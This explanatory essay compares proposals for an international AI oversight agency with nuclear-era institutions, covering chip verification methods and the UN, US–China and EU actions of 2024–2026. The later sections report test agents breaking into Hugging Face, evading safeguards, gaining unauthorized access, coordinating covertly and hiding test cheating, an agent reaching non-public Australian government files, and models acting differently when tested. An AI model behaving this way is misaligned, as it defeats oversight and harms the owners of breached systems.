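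The Collaborative could reward members with access to its models. Eisenhower's nuclear fuel bank was meant to work similarly, but the IAEA lost this source of influence when uranium became plentiful. AI models may lose their value as a reward even sooner, since Ho and colleagues observe that a frontier model is outdated and widely available within a year. They also worry that sharing powerful general-purpose models would spread the danger, which was Molotov's objection to the fuel bank in 1954.

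### Certifying governments

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license models that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. The organization would judge whether the country had adopted these rules and could enforce them.

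Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could start it.

Suppose the fictional state of Marovia has an AI regulator that never checks its data centres. The organization can withdraw Marovia's certificate without entering a building or proving what any company did there. Marovian companies then lose foreign customers and suppliers under other countries' existing laws, without a Security Council vote. If certification requires such laws, a friendly government that keeps trading with Marovia risks losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would have to organize to avoid enforcement, rather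 than to carry it out as they usually do.

The plan works much like the ozone treaty's trade ban, but customs officers can't easily tell whether a Marovian model helped to design a car, whereas they can test a refrigerator for CFCs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and warn that the mandatory trade rules could unravel if a few key markets left.

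The proposal's biggest gap is military AI. It excludes systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because its designers expect agreement on those to be slower and harder. A government could therefore avoid oversight by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry. Euratom has a similar exemption, which allowed France to be a member while developing nuclear weapons.

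Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organization should belong to the UN. They note that the five permanent members of the Security Council shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge.

### Chips as the reward for compliance

Belfield (2024) proposes a combination of four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted online in July 2025. The first is national regulators, which would receive advance notice of large training runs and audit data centres. They might later require approval for these runs. One way to check for a secret run is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work.

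An International AI Agency would align national rules, monitor them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would combine this oversight with promoting research and sharing benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified regulator could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together in a public-private partnership.

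In this design, the agency makes the finding and the countries that export chips impose the penalty. Belfield makes a good case for using chips as leverage. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

But the threat works only on countries that need to import chips and can still get them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so it has already used part of the penalty, as it had with Russian airlines before the FAA downgraded Russia. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project. His proposal also builds on American reporting rules that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025.

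### A draft treaty to stop

The strictest design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text with commentary. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that expects superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations (about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023) and research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. Owners would have to declare any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 model, and a technical body would monitor it. The institute describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

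The treaty's most unusual provision allows a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence to act to prevent it, whether or not the offender has joined the treaty. The member should normally try trade restrictions and sanctions first. As a last resort, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a data centre by force.

Acting without a vote removes the delay that let North Korea build a bomb. It also lets each government judge its own evidence, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the danger of that. The legal basis is weak because the UN Charter's limits on the use of force prevail over other treaties, a problem Baruch's delegation also faced. If the offender were the United States or China, the others would face the choice Baruch's critics described, between war with a great power and tolerating the breach.

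The idea of a moratorium treaty dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed one that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Design | Who sets rules | Who inspects | Who finds a breach | Who imposes a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | The organization | Possibly the organization | Left open | States, through trade and access to technology |
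| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | The organization, with national regulators | National regulators; the organization reviews them | The organization, by refusing a certificate | Certified states, through import and export bans |
| AI agency and chips agreement (Belfield) | National regulators, then the agency | National auditors, later perhaps the agency | The agency, by refusing a certificate | States that export chips |
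| Draft treaty of 2025 | The treaty's members | A technical body, with help from members' intelligence | Any member with credible evidence | Any member, by force if necessary |

None of the four proposals lets the agency itself impose severe penalties. Three rely on others for enforcement, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft lets each member act on its own.

### Lessons from older agreements

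In *Governing Dual-Use Technologies*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements: the IAEA, the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention, the American-Russian treaties on strategic weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate exports of arms and sensitive technology. They examined each one's purpose, powers, governance and cases of non-compliance. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, reasons for states to join, a workable balance of power between them, real enforcement and ways to keep up with technical change. It would also have to protect secrets while giving inspectors enough access to check compliance.

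Some of these aims conflict. States join the Wassenaar Arrangement easily because each still decides for itself what to export, but this also makes the arrangement weak. The treaties on strategic weapons had detailed inspections but no agency, and Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that most of these works do not need the two technologies to be alike, in response to critics who often dismiss such lessons because the technologies differ so much. Researchers use nuclear history to find terms for describing rivalry, to learn from schemes that failed, and to make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. One group has revived the international ownership plan of 1946. Another adapts nuclear deterrence to suggest that rival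 states could discourage a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres behind it.

Hatz is right about the value of the research, but her defence is less helpful to anyone who wants to copy the IAEA because, as she acknowledges, transferring a policy directly requires a close similarity.

### Is AI too different?

Neither governments nor experts agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone in 1946 knew what an atomic bomb could do. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and others argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux thinks a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Supporters of an agency answer that a scientific panel could help build that understanding, and that a small group of countries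 could begin with minimum standards. However, such a group would miss much of the problem if either the United States or China stayed out. Agreement on the danger is also not enough by itself. Governments agreed in 1972 that biological weapons should not exist, but they created no inspectorate.

A second difference is that software leaves fewer traces than uranium, and a thief can copy a finished model. The usual reply is that training a frontier model does leave traces, because it takes a huge number of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

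The reply holds for the newest models but weakens as each one ages. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. An agency that wanted to keep control of that capability would by then have to lower its threshold a hundredfold and watch many more buildings. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk like this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel should keep lowering the threshold, based on tests of what smaller runs can achieve. Belfield accepts that his plan would lose much of its purpose if small or scattered groups of chips became sufficient.

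Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the bomb projects. Critics argue that a treaty between states would therefore fail to reach the main developers. Past cases suggest that private ownership could also make enforcement easier. Chemical inspectors visit private plants, and Euratom could punish a fuel company because the West German government did not want to protect it. Belfield thinks regulators would need to watch only five to ten large companies. Private ownership would lose this advantage if a government began shielding its leading AI company as a source of national power.

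Watson, of the Hudson Institute, raised another objection in an article responding to OpenAI's call, titled *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*. The IAEA did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and it could not keep its inspectors in Iran. Trager and colleagues' answer is to rely on trade rather than the Security Council for enforcement. This would probably work on countries that want to sell AI products abroad, but less well on a government that thought superintelligence would make it safe from everyone else, because no trade penalty is likely to outweigh that. The IAEA's weakness, however, was mostly in punishing violations. An AI agency that could detect a large secret project as reliably as the IAEA accounts for declared uranium would still give other governments a warning they do not have now.

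Countries behind in AI have a different complaint, that an agency would keep them behind. According to Hatz, Boudreaux compares such plans to the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve the American advantage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that export controls and technology blockades reflect a zero-sum mindset and leave less room for cooperation, and it calls for a system centred on the UN. To address the complaint, the agency proposals include shared benefits and board seats for poorer states. Similar concessions helped the IAEA's safeguards grow, but they would not satisfy China, which wants the restricted chips. A UN-centred system would be fairer in principle, but if the Security Council had to enforce it, enforcement would again be subject to the veto.

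The last difficulty is that an AI model may behave differently under inspection, which nuclear material cannot do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points to evidence that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. An agency that certified models by testing them could therefore pass a dangerous one, even if the company had hidden nothing. Counting chips avoids this problem, which is one more reason most designs concentrate on hardware.

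### What inspectors could check in 2026

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The laws he examined in the European Union and the United States relied on companies to report their own computing figures, with no independent technical check.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
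|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Misses chips that an organization owns and runs itself |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | No systematic tests against operators who disguise their work |
| Measurements of power and heat | That a large data centre exists | Usable now for rough detection | Can't separate AI training from, say, climate modelling |
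| Identity checks on customers | Who is renting the chips, and why | Needs engineering work but no new research | A customer can split the work between providers |
| Chips that count their own operations | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

One classifier recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but most of the jobs it flags could still be false alarms. Suppose an inspector checks 1,000 jobs, of which ten are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others. Inspectors would have to follow up all of them, so they could use the classifier to decide what to inspect, but not as the only evidence for a compliance finding.

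*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer method for checking declared work without exposing it. The inspectors' equipment records all data entering and leaving a data centre as hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals almost nothing about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. The inspectors can later ask the operator to show that its declared jobs match the recorded hashes. If the method worked at full scale, it would come close to meeting the requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control that an inspector learn whether a state is complying and little else.

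An international AI agency could inspect only the data centres it knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips cannot rule out secret work elsewhere. The problem is worse for running finished models than for training new ones, because running them takes relatively few chips. To be confident that no secret work was under way, inspectors would have to watch nearly every relevant cluster in the world. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991, when it could account for the declared uranium but did not know what was happening in neighbouring buildings.

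The most ambitious proposals would build enforcement into the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a fixed number of operations, or that run only with a licence. An agency that controlled the licences could halt a breach without the government's consent or a visit to the site. No body in this history has had such power over a state, so governments would fight over who controlled the licences. China would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could switch off. If an international board had control, its voting rule would matter as much as the veto did in 1946. A country that made its own chips could avoid the system.

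These chips are also years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need between 18 months and four years to develop the counting hardware, and another four years to spread it widely. If work began in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. He warns that chip production may by then have spread beyond the few companies whose agreement makes the idea practical.

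*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) suggests first developing tools to enforce American export controls, then using that experience for later international agreements. Data centre visits are an established but intrusive method. Auditors could instead direct a live video tour. The least intrusive option is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a chip responds to a server in California within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 km. The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server and cannot be in China.

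Export controls are a reason to fund these tools now, without waiting for a treaty, but they also associate the tools with one side. UNSCOM lost its standing in Iraq when American intelligence used its inspections for other purposes, and a government that sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold it back may distrust any device first built to enforce them. The location test is also incomplete because it shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing.

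## 2024–2026: the AI bodies governments have created

Governments have not created any of the agencies in these proposals. Since 2024 they have set up a panel of scientists and an annual conference at the UN, and the United States and China have agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. A few countries run institutes that test new models when developers let them. The European Commission is the only body above the national level that can punish an AI company.

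### The UN resolution of August 2025

In September 2024 UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. The UN General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The text founded AI bodies, as resolution 1(I) had founded the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but gave them a much smaller task.

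The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. Unlike the government representatives on the 1946 commission, the panel's scientists are freer to disagree with their governments but can't make commitments on their behalf.

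The Panel's task is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Panel can warn governments of a danger but, unlike the 1946 commission, is not supposed to propose a response.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN conference. Governments, companies and other groups discuss topics ranging from safe systems to open-source models, and two co-chairs write a summary. After the second meeting, the co-chairs are also to seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments to inform a later review.

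The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Unlike the atomic commission, neither body answers to the Security Council, so its permanent members cannot veto their work.

In the 2025 resolution, governments gave the Panel a broad subject but asked it only for a description. The resolution does not oblige any government or company to answer questions, hand over test results or admit visitors. Resolution 1(I) did not do so either, but its sponsors expected the commission to design a system that would. The 2025 resolution mentions no such system, and it excludes military AI.

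The two bodies also have little money of their own and rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, which may come from companies. NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026) reports that unpaid contributions to the UN's regular budget stood at a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. The United States still owed $1.31 billion after a payment in September 2026.

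### The first assessment

The Panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some already do not.

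Control over AI is concentrated. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the industry.

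The Panel acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the thresholds at which they hold a model back. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also notes that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

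The Panel has the same problem as those government experts. It drew on journal articles, preprints, public test scores and company publications, including a post on Google's blog. The IAEA, by contrast, could rely on its own inspectors' measurements when it told governments how much enriched uranium Iran had. If AI companies published less, the Panel would have less to analyse and no right to ask for more.

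The Panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. Its report represents a broad consensus among the members, although none of them has to endorse every point. So Russia and China would find it harder to dismiss than the reports of the Western group that monitors sanctions on North Korea.

Governments discussed the report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Secretary-General Guterres used the meeting to announce a child safety pledge, a network for training and cooperation, a global fund and an initiative on environmental transparency.

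### The brief on AI agents

On 21 September 2026 the Panel issued its first thematic brief, after agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) summarizes the findings. The agents got around the test's safeguards, gained unauthorized internet access and coordinated through an internal software tool that OpenAI had not designed for communication. They also concealed attempts to cheat on the cybersecurity tests. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

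The Panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel also found that overlooking basic cybersecurity practices had contributed. It reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

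The figures for agents and messages match those in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published on 26 August. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The Panel probably relied on such accounts, since it had no right to see the records. It could write a detailed brief within two months of the attack because the companies had disclosed so much, and it might have had nothing to write about if the developer had been more secretive.

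### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days later France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a Council meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry available to more people.

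This argument has a precedent in resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004. It ordered every UN member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. If the Council determined that some uses of frontier AI threatened the peace, it could order similar laws on AI. But all 15 Council members voted for resolution 1540, and any permanent member could veto a similar resolution on AI.

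The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. Russia also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, so two permanent members of the Security Council had rejected international controls before anyone proposed a binding text.

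Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Guterres had used almost the same words in July to promote the Panel's report and urge governments to act together. Kratsios concluded instead that governments should share best practices and build expertise at home. That is reasonable advice for the United States, where many of the leading developers are, but less helpful to the many governments that, as the Panel found, lack the staff to assess a frontier model and depend on systems they cannot inspect.

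The companies asked for more international oversight than the American government would accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks and for fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. Verification would be harder than the ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons.

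### China's alternative

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. He wanted more open-source AI and more cooperation, and said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. He also invited other countries to join China's initiative on AI governance.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed the institutional part of China's plan, a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to keep AI from being limited to a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products. The proposal focused on access and cooperation, and did not set out powers to inspect developers or penalize states.

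The Chinese plan may still attract many members. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Like Eisenhower's fuel bank, the plan offers them technology as a reason to join, and it could spread the danger along with the technology. The Panel points out that once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. An organisation that spread powerful open models would make later controls harder.

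Open models also have defensive uses. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

### The US–China channel

President Trump received President Xi at the White House the day after the Council meeting. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

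The Center on International Cooperation describes the deal as narrow. It resembles a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a channel can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which is a danger when AI agents break into computers abroad. Because each government still decides what to tell the other, the channel requires little trust, but it would not expose a project that either government wanted to hide.

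### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Since August 2025 they have had to document their models and publish a summary of the data they trained them on. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

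1. It can demand documents and answers from the company.
2. If these are not enough, or independent experts have warned of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outsiders to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. It can tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine a company that breaks its duties, withholds documents or access, or ignores an instruction. The limit is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

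The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining a company for keeping evaluators out, much as Baruch wanted in 1946.

Before August 2026 the Commission relied mainly on a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. By December it had held its new powers for four months. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine, so even a case opened on the first day would probably not have led to a fine by then. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

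The Act's penalties fall on companies, as Euratom's do, but a powerful government might protect these companies. In September 2025 Trump threatened trade retaliation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. The Act also exempts military AI and largely exempts research and testing before release. The Commission could do nothing if the fictional state of Marovia built a dangerous model for its army, or if a Marovian company built one but never offered it in Europe.

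A single government can act faster than an international body against a company in its own territory. In June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body in this history has been able to stop a technology worldwide in this way. But other countries had no say in the decision, which also raised questions about the evidence for it and how it could be reviewed.

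### Testing by agreement

Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States created a counterpart, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models before and after release. These institutes have technical staff that most governments lack, and they can examine models directly, while the UN Panel can only read about them. But they need the developer's permission to do so, and they can't stop a release if the results are bad.

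| Body | Setting binding rules | Obtaining information | Entering sites or examining models | Making a compliance finding | Imposing a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | No | Published research and what others volunteer | No | No | No |
| UN Dialogue | No | What participants say | No | No | No |
| Security Council | Possible, subject to the veto | Possible, subject to the veto | Possible, subject to the veto | Possible, subject to the veto | Possible, subject to the veto |
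| US–China channel | None announced | What each government tells the other | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| China's proposed organisation | Not specified in 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| European Commission | EU law sets the duties; the Commission can adjust some thresholds | Can demand documents | Can examine models | Yes, subject to the courts | Fines and limits on sale in the EU |
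| National testing institutes | No | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | No, they report test results | No |

An Australian case shows how little this offers a country outside the EU. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics website and reached non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed this in New York on the day of the Council meeting. A later government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

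If Australia had wanted OpenAI's full records and the company had refused, the UN Panel could not have demanded them, and an American veto could have blocked any order from the Security Council. Australia is not part of the US–China channel. The agent was still in testing, so even the European Commission might have lacked jurisdiction over a similar intrusion in Europe. Australia would have had to rely on its own courts or on help from the US government.

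### December 2026 and after

Guterres leaves office as Secretary-General on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member before the General Assembly can appoint them. The Secretary-General proposes the Panel's members, provides its staff and, under Article 99 of the Charter, can bring a threat to peace before the Council.

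AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported in September that one contender wanted AI controls like those on nuclear weapons. A Secretary-General could argue for such controls but could not create them, as Guterres acknowledged in 2023. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* gives the results of the tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November:

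| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina), head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

The permanent members disagree about AI as well as the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Because the ballots are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much AI has affected the voting.

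On 15 December the General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI, to build support for the second Dialogue. Governments that want stronger bodies will have two recent proposals to discuss. In September, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, signed a call for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign. Singapore then proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, beginning with tests and incident reports that can be compared across borders. Biometric Update points out that such a convention would still need to specify whether an international body could enforce it.

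Singapore's approach resembles the loose agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol, but AI developers, unlike the makers of CFCs, have no substitute to sell.

The second Dialogue is planned for New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both the Panel and the Dialogue in the session that opens that September. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not close the Panel alone, whereas Russia was able to close the panel on North Korea with a veto. But the United States could make the Panel's work harder by paying its UN dues late.
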